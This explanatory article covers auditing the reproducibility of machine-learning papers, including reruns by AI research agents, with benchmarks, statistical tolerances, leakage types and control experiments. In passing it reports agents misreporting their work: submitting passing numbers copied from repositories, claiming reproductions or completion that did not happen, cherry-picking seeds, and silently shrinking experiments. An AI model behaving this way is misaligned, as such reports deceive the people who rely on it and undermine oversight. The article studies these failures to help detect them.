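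Machine learning has relied more on volunteers. Joelle Pineau launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge in 2018 to invite researchers to repeat published work, and in 2019 the NeurIPS conference ran a programme that combined the challenge with a code policy and a checklist for authors. NeurIPS announced in *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the challenge is now an official track at NeurIPS 2026. A study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, after which the track's committee checks only that it fits the scope. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS welcomes failures to reproduce as well as confirmations. Acceptance therefore doesn't show whether the original paper held up, and readers have to check the reproduction study to find out.

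### From claim to verdict

A new paper by a research agent usually has no badge, so the auditor has to do the committee's work. The steps below follow *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce machine-learning papers.

1. Choose the cheapest run that would establish the claim. Papers tend to headline their largest model, but a smaller experiment often supports the same claim. SharpZO, a method for adapting models that handle images and text, has one result that takes about 13 minutes on a single GPU. A match there leaves the paper's other numbers unchecked.
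2. Write down the metric, the dataset, the reported value and the tolerance before running anything. For SharpZO, the target is 79.42% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.
3. Build the environment from the recorded software versions. If the code needs a repair, make the smallest one that works and keep a copy of the change.
4. Do a short test run, then the full run. Save the log and the raw outputs where nobody can edit them afterwards.
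5. Calculate the metric from the raw outputs and compare it with the target. A near miss is not a reason to widen the tolerance.
6. Record the outcome as matched, mismatched or blocked, and state the cause of any block. A run on a smaller model or less data also needs its own label, because it is a different experiment.

Repairs to released code deserve more attention than they usually get. In one of RECLAIM's papers, the method uses a setting of 0.9, but the released training script never passes it on, so the code trains at 0.5 without an error message. An auditor who ran the released command would have tested the wrong method. An agent noticed this, fixed one line, trained with five seeds and got an average precision of 98.90, compared with 98.89 in the paper.

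AI agents can make many of these repairs. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) studies coding agents that edit broken analyses written in R and rerun them. The auditor should still read every edit, because an agent can get a script to run by changing what the script calculates.

### How far apart two sound runs can be

Two runs of the same training code with different random seeds give different scores, because the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Hardware adds smaller differences even when the seed is the same. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs add numbers in varying orders, and over thousands of training steps these rounding differences can grow into a visible change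 in the score.

The right tolerance depends on how much the score varies and on how many seeds went into each average. If the paper averages $n$ seeds with a standard deviation of $s$, and the auditor averages $m$ new seeds, a reasonable tolerance is

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{m}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the fact that a few seeds give only a rough estimate of $s$. For a tolerance that a sound result would miss about one time in 20, $t$ is 4.30 for three seeds in the paper, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten. The table uses a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

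| Seeds in the paper | Seeds in the rerun | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | ±2.0 points |
| 3 | 3 | ±1.4 points |
| 5 | 5 | ±0.7 points |
| 10 | 10 | ±0.4 points |

Using 2 for $t$, a common shortcut, would wrongly reject about 18% of sound results based on three seeds. If the paper reports only one seed, the auditor can run several and use their standard deviation instead. The formula assumes that the authors didn't choose their seeds based on the results.

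Rerunning an experiment with the original seed tests whether the code produced the reported number, while using new seeds tests whether that number depended on luck. If the rerun only evaluates a saved model on a fixed test set, with no random sampling, its result should match the original almost exactly. On 500 items, a gap of one percentage point means that at least five answers changed, which needs an explanation.

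RECLAIM uses the tolerance stated in the paper, or accepts anything within 5% of the reported value if none is stated. For SharpZO, that allows any accuracy from about 75.4% to 83.4%. A range this wide can hide the failure of the claim that matters. One paper reports that a technique called LayerNorm Scaling lowers a language model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts new text) from 26.73 to 25.76. The 5% range around 25.76 runs from about 24.5 to 27.0, so a rerun that only matched the old method's score would still be accepted.

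An agent reran each version once and got 24.93 with the technique and 25.07 without it. Both results fall within the tolerance, and the one without the technique is closer to the target. The improvement shrank from 0.97 to 0.14. RECLAIM's grader noted the smaller gap but still marked the paper as reproduced. An auditor checking an improvement should rerun both methods and set a tolerance for the difference between their results.

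### RECLAIM

Salunkhe and colleagues drew 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and sorted them by what the authors had released. Papers in the Run tier come with code, data and trained weights. In the Retrain tier the weights are missing, so an agent has to train the model. In the Reimplement tier there is no code, so the agent has to write it. For each paper the team set one target and a budget of 8, 32 or 96 hours on an H100 GPU. Four agents then tried each paper once.

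| Agent | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

With 34 papers and one attempt at each, the true rate behind the 41% could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 58%. Reimplementation is clearly harder for the strongest agent, but the gap between Run and Retrain could be due to chance. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents available today would probably score higher.

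Claude Sonnet 5 graded the runs. It ignored each agent's own verdict, traced the reported number to the command that produced it, and recalculated scores from the saved outputs where the log was unclear. This mattered because the agents' own verdicts were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but the grader confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had ten confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed.

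Three people also scored the 396 runs that started, without seeing the grader's scores. The grader's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 of 0.82 against theirs. If the people had marked 73 runs as reproduced, as the grader did, they and the grader would have agreed on about 60 of them. Only one person scored each run, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The grader also relied on logs that the agents could have edited, and the benchmark has no safeguard like the outside copy of a hash chain's last fingerprint.

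### Why the agents stopped early

The failed attempts used an average of only 29% of their GPU budget, partly because the budgets were generous. Salunkhe and colleagues estimated that all 100 targets together need about 1,154 hours, and each agent received 2,552. But the agents used only about 41% of the estimated need. On the papers with the largest budgets, they used 6.2% of the budget and reproduced one target in 48 attempts. More GPU time would not have helped most of the failed attempts.

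A language model sorted the 400 attempts by their main outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Right experiment, result outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced | 72 |
| Agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked it | 63 |
| Agent ran a different experiment | 46 |
| Agent measured the wrong model, dataset or split | 38 |
| Experiment started but gave no number | 31 |
| Software would not install or build | 24 |
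| Agent never launched the experiment | 13 |
| Agent reported a number it found in the repository | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

In most of these failures, the agent treats the task as finished or gives up long before the budget runs out. On one paper about image classification, MiniMax-M2.7 reimplemented the baseline and got 54.21%, while the paper reports 61.4%. The gap meant something was wrong with the reimplementation, but the agent built the new method on top of it anyway and reached 40.82% against a target of 65.9%.

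The agents that succeeded tended to check such intermediate numbers before spending GPU time. They also ran the authors' scripts more often, in 58 of the 73 successes compared with 160 of the 299 labelled failures. Short test runs made less difference, which suggests that checking against a number from the paper is more useful than checking that the code runs.

The 76 results outside the tolerance are harder to interpret. Nobody reproduced these papers by hand on the same machines, so the misses could come from the agent, chance or errors in the papers. The hardware also caused some of the installation failures. RECLAIM's machines use Arm processors, and several packages had no ready-made version for them. A different computer might have avoided the problem, so an auditor should record such a case as blocked.

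The most worrying attempts for an audit are the nine in which the agent ran the experiment, missed the target, found a passing value in the authors' repository and submitted that instead. The numbers in an AI agent's rerun therefore need to be traced to the runs that produced them, just like those in the original paper.

### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions

The largest attempt to rerun a conference's experiments took place in the summer of 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, invited people to use their coding agents to reproduce papers from the ICML conference. Abubakar Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, published that August, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days. The logbooks cover 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims, or about 16 claims per paper.

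An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 papers (about 12%). It found that 23% had at least one claim that a participant had falsified or that was in dispute. Independent teams reached conflicting results for 242 papers, or 11% of the total. The rate must be higher among papers that more than one team tried, so an auditor shouldn't treat one agent's rerun as conclusive.

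The budget and the rules explain some of the conflict. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the first 750 participants to apply could each get $20 of GPU credit, enough for about ten H100-hours at the price Salunkhe and colleagues use. In its guide for the agents, Hugging Face asked for at least one substantial run per claim where feasible, and told agents to label small-scale tests as "toy" and state what had prevented a full run. Agents could also replace a paper's language model with a similar open one if the model wasn't the paper's contribution. Two teams could therefore follow the rules and still test different things.

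In a logbook for the *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant rightly marked a claim as inconclusive because testing it required training a model, which their paid access didn't allow. For another claim, the participant asked a commercial model some questions and called the answers "directionally consistent" with the paper, which is much weaker evidence than a rerun.

The word "falsified" covers a similar range. One participant's *Falsification logbook* rejects all six claims of a paper by redoing arithmetic on its published numbers, without running any model. Such a check can find real mistakes, but one of the six objections is that a group contains four tasks, while the paper claims three. That may be a wording error, and it doesn't challenge the experiments.

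Salunkhe and colleagues report that the judge had instructions to distrust each logbook's own verdict, and that the organisers rechecked every claimed falsification. Some were wrong, but others held up, including those that found a flawed theorem about robustness, a training formula that differed between the paper and the code, and a score distorted by filler tokens. Abid also contacted authors, and several had confirmed the findings and begun corrections. He concludes that people still have to spot flawed assumptions and judge results that aren't numbers.

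Incentives are another reason to check again. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) describes a leaderboard based on verified claims and a separate $500 prize for the best falsification, so participants could gain by verifying or falsifying a claim. The organisers therefore read the winning logbooks themselves instead of relying on points.

### Social science, and papers already known to run

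Results from social science look much better than RECLAIM's. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code and Codex could both reproduce a large share of published findings, Claude Code substantially more than Codex. The rates were well above those other researchers had reported for earlier agents on similar benchmarks. The team found little sign that the agents were mainly recalling results from their training data.

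The task is easier because a typical social science analysis runs a few statistical models on a fixed dataset, which takes minutes and involves little or no randomness, so the numbers should match closely. Alizadeh and colleagues also used stronger agents than Salunkhe and colleagues.

In their study, subtle wording in the prompt could push the agents to try different versions of an analysis until one gave the hoped-for result. The prompt for a rerun should therefore not suggest which result is wanted, and a separate script should make the final comparison.

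Judging whether a paper's results can be reproduced is harder than rerunning its code, because the agent must also notice discrepancies and decide whether they matter. In REPRO-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 112 social science papers, an agent gets each paper with its data and code and rates how far the results can be reproduced. The best existing agent in the original test rated only 21.4% of the papers correctly. PaperRepro, a 2026 system that *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) cites, automates the same kind of assessment.

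The choice of papers also has a large effect on success rates. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can rerun released code and recover known results, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models score close to the maximum. But CORE-Bench includes only papers whose results somebody had already reproduced from the code, so any failure is the agent's fault. It excludes papers with missing files, dead links or broken scripts.

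In Samuel and Mietchen's study of biomedical notebooks, 73% of the notebooks that ran to the end reproduced their saved results, but only 5.6% of all those attempted did. Both rates come from the same software and notebooks, but a benchmark built only from those that ran to the end would make successful reruns look routine. RECLAIM avoids part of this problem because its team checked that the artifacts existed but not that they gave the right answer.

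An auditor facing an unknown paper should expect results closer to RECLAIM's, which affects how to interpret a failed rerun. Suppose that 80% of an agent's main claims are sound, and that the rerunning agent matches 41% of the sound claims and, by luck or a loose tolerance, 5% of the unsound ones. A match raises the probability that a claim is sound from 80% to 97%. A failure lowers it only to 71%, because this agent fails on most sound claims too. If the agent matched 95% of sound claims, a failure would lower the probability to about 17%. Before counting a failed rerun against a paper, the auditor should therefore test the rerunning agent on a few similar papers whose results are known to be reproducible.

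## Errors that remain when the code runs and the numbers match

Rerunning the code repeats any mistake in the code or data, as with the earlier script that let test examples into the training set. A match therefore shows that the code produced the number, but the number may not mean what the paper claims. ReAgent, for example, found eight repositories that reproduced their results with the wrong method.

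In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the reviewer reran all five first drafts by research agents and got the reported numbers every time, but asked for major revisions to four, mostly because of how the agents had interpreted their results. One regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the original. Its abstract claimed an improvement from a set of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the data), although scrambled embeddings had changed the results just as much. The agent had written a rule in advance for this situation but didn't apply it.

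### Leakage

Leakage often comes from doing two steps in the wrong order. Suppose an agent has 10,000 random yes-or-no measurements for each of 50 patients, half of whom have a disease. About 33 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 35 of the 50 patients by chance. If the agent picks one of these and only then sets 15 patients aside as a test set, its model will score about 70% on patients it has supposedly never seen, although no model can do better than guessing. A rerun will pick the same measurement and get the same score. The only sign of the error is that the code selects the measurement before it splits the data.

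Leakage is a much older problem than research agents. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of machine-learning errors in 17 scientific fields and found leakage in every one. The errors affected 329 papers, which is probably an undercount because most reviews checked only the papers, not their code. They distinguish eight types of leakage, and the last column below lists places an auditor could look for each.

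| Type | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The agent scores the model on its training data | The files that the training and evaluation scripts load |
| Preparation on all the data | The agent fills gaps with averages that include the test data | Any filling, scaling or resampling before the split |
| Selection of inputs on all the data | The 50 patients above | Any selection step before the split |
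| Duplicates | The same record is in both sets | A comparison of the rows in the two sets |
| Inputs that reveal the answer | Blood-pressure medication as a predictor of high blood pressure | The list of input columns |
| Data from the future | Some test records are older than the training records | The dates in both sets |
| Related examples | Images of one patient are in both sets | Patient or source identifiers |
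| Unrepresentative test set | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases | Filters that remove test examples |

Code can look clean even when there is leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan examined political science papers claiming that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression. All the papers had leakage, and the complex models were not substantially better once it was corrected. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and two others reused a dataset filled in this way. An auditor reading only the later papers' training scripts could have seen a proper split and missed the leak, which was in the data file. An audit for leakage should therefore go back to the raw data.

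The flipped-label test by Luo and colleagues, described earlier, found no training on the test data. But it flags a run only when accuracy exceeds the limit set by the flipped labels, so it can miss leaks in weak models. Nine of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 60%, so a leak could have added several points without pushing them over the limit of 70% or 80%. In another run, the system generated its own dataset and scored 66%, under a limit of 70%, so the test didn't flag it. In its log, the system justified the switch as a way to speed up training or prototyping, but it didn't mention the switch in the paper.

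### Weak baselines

An agent can make a new method look good by tuning the baseline less. It might try 30 combinations of settings for its own method and run the baseline once with the default settings. The gap between the two scores is then partly due to the extra tuning. Rerunning the code repeats the unequal tuning and produces the same gap.

If the logs are complete, the auditor can count the runs and settings that the agent tried for each method. The auditor can also compare the baseline's score with the published score on the same dataset. Ding and colleagues recommend that papers state where the baseline's code came from, how much tuning it received and what the agent changed.

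AI judges may not be good at spotting weak baselines. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' reanalysis of the verdicts from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, submissions failed 8% of the criteria about honest baselines and 5% of those about selective reporting, but 52% of those about whether the paper matches the code. Weak baselines and selective reporting may be less common than mismatches between paper and code. But a paper that accurately reports an untuned baseline contradicts nothing in its files, so a judge looking for contradictions would have little reason to fail it.

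### The best of 20 runs

Suppose a method's accuracy varies from seed to seed around an average of 80.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. An agent runs 20 seeds and reports the best one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $n$ runs is

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma, \qquad c_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx$$

where $\mu$ is the average, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For 20 runs, $c_n$ is about 1.87, so the best run beats the average by about 0.93 points through luck alone.

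| Runs | $c_n$ | Expected gain from reporting the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.58 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.93 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 points |

The paper would typically report about 80.9%, and rerunning the winning seed would return the same number, apart from small differences caused by hardware. If a rival method averages 80.5% over all its seeds, the paper's method would appear better even though it is worse.

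Rerunning with new seeds often doesn't expose the problem either. If the paper reports one run and the auditor runs five, the tolerance formula from the previous section allows a gap of about 1.5 points, so a lucky gain of 0.93 would usually pass. The formula holds only if nobody chose the seed for its result, which the auditor can check in the logs. Signs of selection include many runs with the same settings, unusual seed numbers such as 3, 11 and 16, and result files for runs that the paper never mentions. If those files exist, the auditor can replace the reported score with the average of all 20 runs.

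Reporting several seeds doesn't rule out selection. The average of the best three out of 20 is still about 0.73 points too high, and the small spread among them will make the result look reliable. Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates scores more than choosing one run for all of them. If an agent tests 20 runs on five datasets, and luck is independent across datasets, picking the single run with the best overall average adds about 0.42 points. Picking the best run for each dataset adds the full 0.93 to every score.

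Agents in InnovationEval, Owen's 2026 study for Epoch AI, did this. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, the transcripts show that the agents were aware of the practice, and little of the claimed improvement remained after the selection was removed. The summary mentions no automated detector, so it doesn't show how often one would catch such selection. A program that traces numbers to result files would probably miss it, because every reported score came from a real run.

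In Luo and colleagues' study, the cause was the systems' design. AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory both choose which experiment to develop or report with an internal scoring step that has access to the test results, so swapping the candidates' test scores, as described earlier, changed which ones the systems chose. The swap is artificial, because the candidate that does best in validation usually does best on the test too. The experiment therefore shows that test scores influence the choice, but it doesn't measure how much they inflate the results in an ordinary paper. An auditor can check for this flaw by reading the code that ranks the candidates.

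Even with access to the logs and code, Luo and colleagues' AI auditor missed 33 of the 100 cases of faulty selection, more than for any of the other three problems. To catch faulty selection, an auditor has to compare everything the agent ran with what it reported, because no single line of code will look wrong.

Selection is less harmful if the paper discloses it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, states that it runs each configuration three times and reports the best valid score, so a reader can expect selection to raise the score by up to about 0.85 standard deviations. Ding and colleagues found that 67% of the 24 research systems they surveyed state the number of attempts and the selection rule.

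In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), reviewers found no hidden or misrepresented experiments, although seven of 11 people surveyed expected the agent to cherry-pick or keep trying analyses until one worked. The agent also supplied one script that reproduced every result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the researchers whose unpublished questions the agents had worked on still rejected both papers.

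### The wrong metric

A script can calculate a metric correctly even though the metric doesn't measure what the paper claims. If 2% of the patients in a test set have a disease, a model that always answers "healthy" is 98% accurate but detects no cases. A paper could report the 98% as evidence that the model detects the disease, and every rerun would reproduce that figure. Four of the 20 reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected describe errors in the choice of metric.

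The auditor should read the evaluation function, write down in words what it calculates, and compare that with the claim. The metric's name is too ambiguous for this comparison, because "accuracy" may be an average over examples or over classes, and "F1" has several versions.

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents choose metrics that make their results look better. They defined two equally valid metrics for a made-up task and added errors to the test labels that lowered one score more than the other. They found no sign of deliberate misuse, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the first metric in all 20 runs when the task description listed that one first, and usually reported both when the order was reversed. AI Scientist-v2 used neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs, instead reporting others such as F1 or the training loss.

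### Faulty benchmarks

The benchmark can also be wrong. If 25 of 500 test items have incorrect answers, a perfect method scores 95%, and a method that has learned the same mistakes from similar training data can score higher. A two-point lead is only ten items, so the faulty ones could account for all of it. These errors don't appear in the code, which only loads the file. An auditor has to read some of the test items, starting with those on which the two methods disagree.

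Sometimes the "true" answers used to check a result aren't independent of the thing being tested. In one run in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the same database supplied both the "true" answers and the labels for the audit that the agent was evaluating. Using a well-known dataset doesn't guarantee correct results either, since seven of Kapoor and Narayanan's 20 reviews found errors in studies that used standard datasets.

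A sound benchmark can still be a poor choice. Luo and colleagues gave AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory 20 datasets of varying difficulty under random names and asked each system to pick four. When the task description included the best earlier score on each dataset, which revealed the easy ones, 47.1% of AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, the share was 18.0%. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. The planning files recorded these choices, but a final paper that names four datasets may not mention the other 16.

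### Quiet cuts to data and training

When an experiment is too slow or crashes, an agent may shrink it by using fewer examples, shorter training or a smaller model. The cut is in the code, so a rerun repeats it. Signs of a cut include a slice such as the `[:20]` described earlier, a low limit on training steps in the settings file, and a log that stops after fewer training passes than the paper states. Alfaqeeh and colleagues give examples of a paper that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine, and of an "identical schedule" that differs between conditions in the logs.

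An agent's statement that it finished a task is weak evidence that it did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a test on 97 scientific workflows in which about three-quarters of the unsuccessful runs (641 of 849) ended with the agent reporting that it had finished the task.

In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a system called ABE-Ralph to look for such cuts. They had it reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning papers from 12 fields. Before each run, a contract listed the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines, expected results and essential parts of the method. About 93% of the runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 were free of the five failure types in the table, and some runs had several of them.

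| Failure type | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete experiment | 16 | For DDIM, an image generator, the agent completed 4 of 12 planned conditions |
| Unannounced change to the procedure | 6 | The agent trained PEGASUS, a summarization model, from scratch for three passes instead of starting from the trained version |
| Core method or comparison missing | 5 | For SimCLR, an image model, the agent queued the baselines but never ran them |
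| Conclusion reversed by small scale | 4 | Vision Transformer lost to older image models after training on little data |
| Result saved under an unexpected name | 2 | The file said "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

The last type is a formatting problem, and the results may be sound. The fourth type is a risk for an auditor, because a method that only works at scale can look like a failure in a small rerun. The most misleading report concerned PPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. All nine runs on continuous-control tasks crashed, but the report claimed success on them based on a result from a much simpler task, balancing a pole.

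To find these failures, ABE-Ralph uses one program to check the results file, a language model to compare the agent's report with the paper's claims, and another program to search the code for the required parts. It then assigns a failure type by searching the findings for phrases such as "from scratch" or "time budget". Yu and colleagues did not have people check the runs independently, so the system's recall is unknown, and some of the 13 clean runs may contain errors.

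The published pseudocode suggests that the checks would miss some errors. Its results check only confirms that the expected datasets and method appear in the file, although the paper's formula also requires the scores to be close to the original. The code search looks for component names, so it would accept a component that exists but does little. If the agent used a tenth of the data and its report doesn't mention this, the language model may be unable to detect it. Yu and colleagues give two accounts of the failure in their reproduction of RAG, a method that looks up documents before answering. In one, the agent replaced the text generator with simple string matching, and in the other, the generator answered from memory when the lookup failed.

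An experiment can get a clean verdict without being full-size. The contract for DPR, a search method that ABE-Ralph rated clean, specifies a reduced version with fewer training passes that fits on a laptop's graphics card. The reduction is stated in the contract, but the run still supports a weaker claim than the original paper's.

ABE-Ralph also needs a published paper to compare with. A research agent's new study has none, so the auditor has to compare the study with the agent's original plan. If the agent wrote that plan after it saw how much computing time it had, the plan may already describe the smaller setup. Control experiments can then show whether that setup can detect the effect at all.

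## Control experiments that test the setup

A control experiment is an extra run whose correct outcome the auditor knows in advance. For example, if an agent claims that its model predicts a disease from blood samples, the auditor can assign the diagnoses at random and run the same code. No model can predict random diagnoses, so if the score stays high, the setup is producing it. This works even for a new study with no published result to compare with.

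| Control | Outcome in a sound setup | What a different outcome suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Accuracy at chance level | Leakage, or selection on the test set |
| Constant or random predictor | Much lower score than the method's | A metric or test set that rewards guessing |
| Untrained model | Much lower score than the trained model's | A score that doesn't depend on what the model learned |
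| Input with the signal removed, such as blank images | Accuracy at chance level | A clue somewhere else, such as the file names |
| Planted effect of known size | The setup finds the effect | A bug, or a test too weak to find the effect |
| Claimed component removed | Clearly lower score | A gain that comes from something else |
| Fresh seeds | Similar score | A lucky or selected seed |
| New test data | Similar score | A method fitted to the old test set |

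Shuffling the labels is a negative control, in which a sound setup should find no effect. Planting a known effect is a positive control, which a sound setup should detect. A paper that reports no effect needs a positive control, because a broken setup can also find nothing.

Comparison with the untrained model can also reveal that saved weights never loaded. Yu and colleagues note that an agent may silently use random weights when a saved model fails to load. Its "trained" model would then score about the same as the untrained one.

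Each control should change only one thing. Ding and colleagues describe agents that change a method, a dataset and a setting at once and credit their own idea with the whole gain. They found that few research agents check for this. They also cite research on finding which step caused an agent's failure. In that research, rerunning the work with one step changed was far more reliable than asking a language model, which did little better than chance.

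### A shuffled-label test

Suppose an agent reports 83% accuracy on a yes-or-no task with 200 test items, half of them "yes". The auditor shuffles the labels across the whole dataset and reruns everything, from data preparation to the final score. The inputs now carry no information about the labels, so each answer is a coin toss. The standard deviation of the accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035,$$

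or about 3.5 points. A score between 43% and 57% would be unremarkable. If the shuffled run scores 61%, it is about three standard deviations above chance, which happens in roughly 0.1% of clean runs. The most likely explanation is that information about the test labels is reaching the model.

A single shuffled run can miss smaller leaks. If the agent's code keeps the best of 20 independent attempts on the test set, the shuffled score will average about 56.6%, which one clean run could reach by luck. Averaging the scores over 20 shuffles reduces the standard deviation to about 0.8 points, so 56.6% stands out clearly.

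The auditor has to shuffle the labels before any step that uses them. In the earlier example of the 50 patients, the agent selected a measurement before it set the test patients aside. If the auditor shuffles the labels first and then reruns the selection, the code will find another measurement that matches them by chance and score about 70%, which exposes the leak. If the auditor shuffles after the selection, the score will be about 50% and the faulty code will pass.

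Shuffling the labels also misses leaks in the data. If a model predicts high blood pressure and one of its inputs is blood-pressure medication, shuffling breaks the link between the medication and the label, so the score falls to 50% as it would without a leak. Shuffling misses duplicates too if each copy gets its own random label. The auditor can catch them by giving all copies of a record, or all images of a patient, the same shuffled label.

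*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of language models' internal states, shuffles labels the same way for all items from one scenario. Where the analysis chose a setting from the data, the study chooses it again in each of 1,000 shuffles.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares scores from true and shuffled labels on real brain recordings. On one dataset, the true labels gave a score of 0.793, while 100 shuffles averaged 0.502 with a standard deviation of 0.010. For distinguishing two kinds of dementia, the true labels gave 0.670 and the shuffles averaged 0.517, but with a standard deviation of 0.106. The reported p-value of 0.099 implies that nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well as the true labels, so the score of 0.670 could easily be luck, although it looks well above chance.

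### What controls have overturned

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the training labels perfectly but could only guess on new pictures. High training accuracy on shuffled labels is therefore normal, and only the test accuracy matters to an auditor.

Controls have also cast doubt on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that led to a classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared maps from a trained network with maps from an untrained one and from one trained on shuffled labels. Some widely used methods produced much the same map for all three networks, and an edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM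 among the methods that failed, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed.

In reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. The check is still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats it as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't establish that a map is right.

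A probe is a small model trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal representation of the word. Researchers took high probe accuracy as evidence that the language model had learned grammar, but the probe may have memorised the answers instead. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and training the same probes to predict it. A probe can only learn random tags by memorising them, so they subtracted its accuracy on the random tags from its accuracy on the real ones and called the difference selectivity. Popular probes of ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes of ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those of its second, but the second layer's were substantially more selective, so it was unclear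 which layer represents parts of speech better.

The control task also had faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that it is too easy for a probe that memorises, because each word always gets the same random tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new type of probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a representation contains no information about the random tags. That assumption fails when a representation identifies the word, because this is enough to look up its tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which removes the need to tune probes for selectivity.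 Control tasks are still used, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech tags.

The latest control experiments test sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied them to language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the tool has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues recommend random baselines as a routine check.

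In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built baselines by keeping parts of the autoencoder random or close to random and training the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing (changing a model's behaviour through a feature), compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders.

As a positive control, they also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and tested four types of autoencoder on it. All four explained about 71% of the variance, the usual measure of success, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Sparse autoencoders may still find real features in language models, but the share of variance they explain can't establish that they do.

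### Agents and their controls

An auditor can also run a control on the agent instead of its code. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, gave an agent based on GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). For each dataset, it analyzed the real data 100 times and a shuffled copy 100 times. The team made the copy by shuffling every column separately, which destroys all relationships between columns. The team also varied details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as column names.

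A "yes" passed if the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those on the shuffled data. Five datasets passed both checks. A dataset on California schools passed only the first, with an average of 55.8 but too much overlap with the shuffled copy. The other five failed both.

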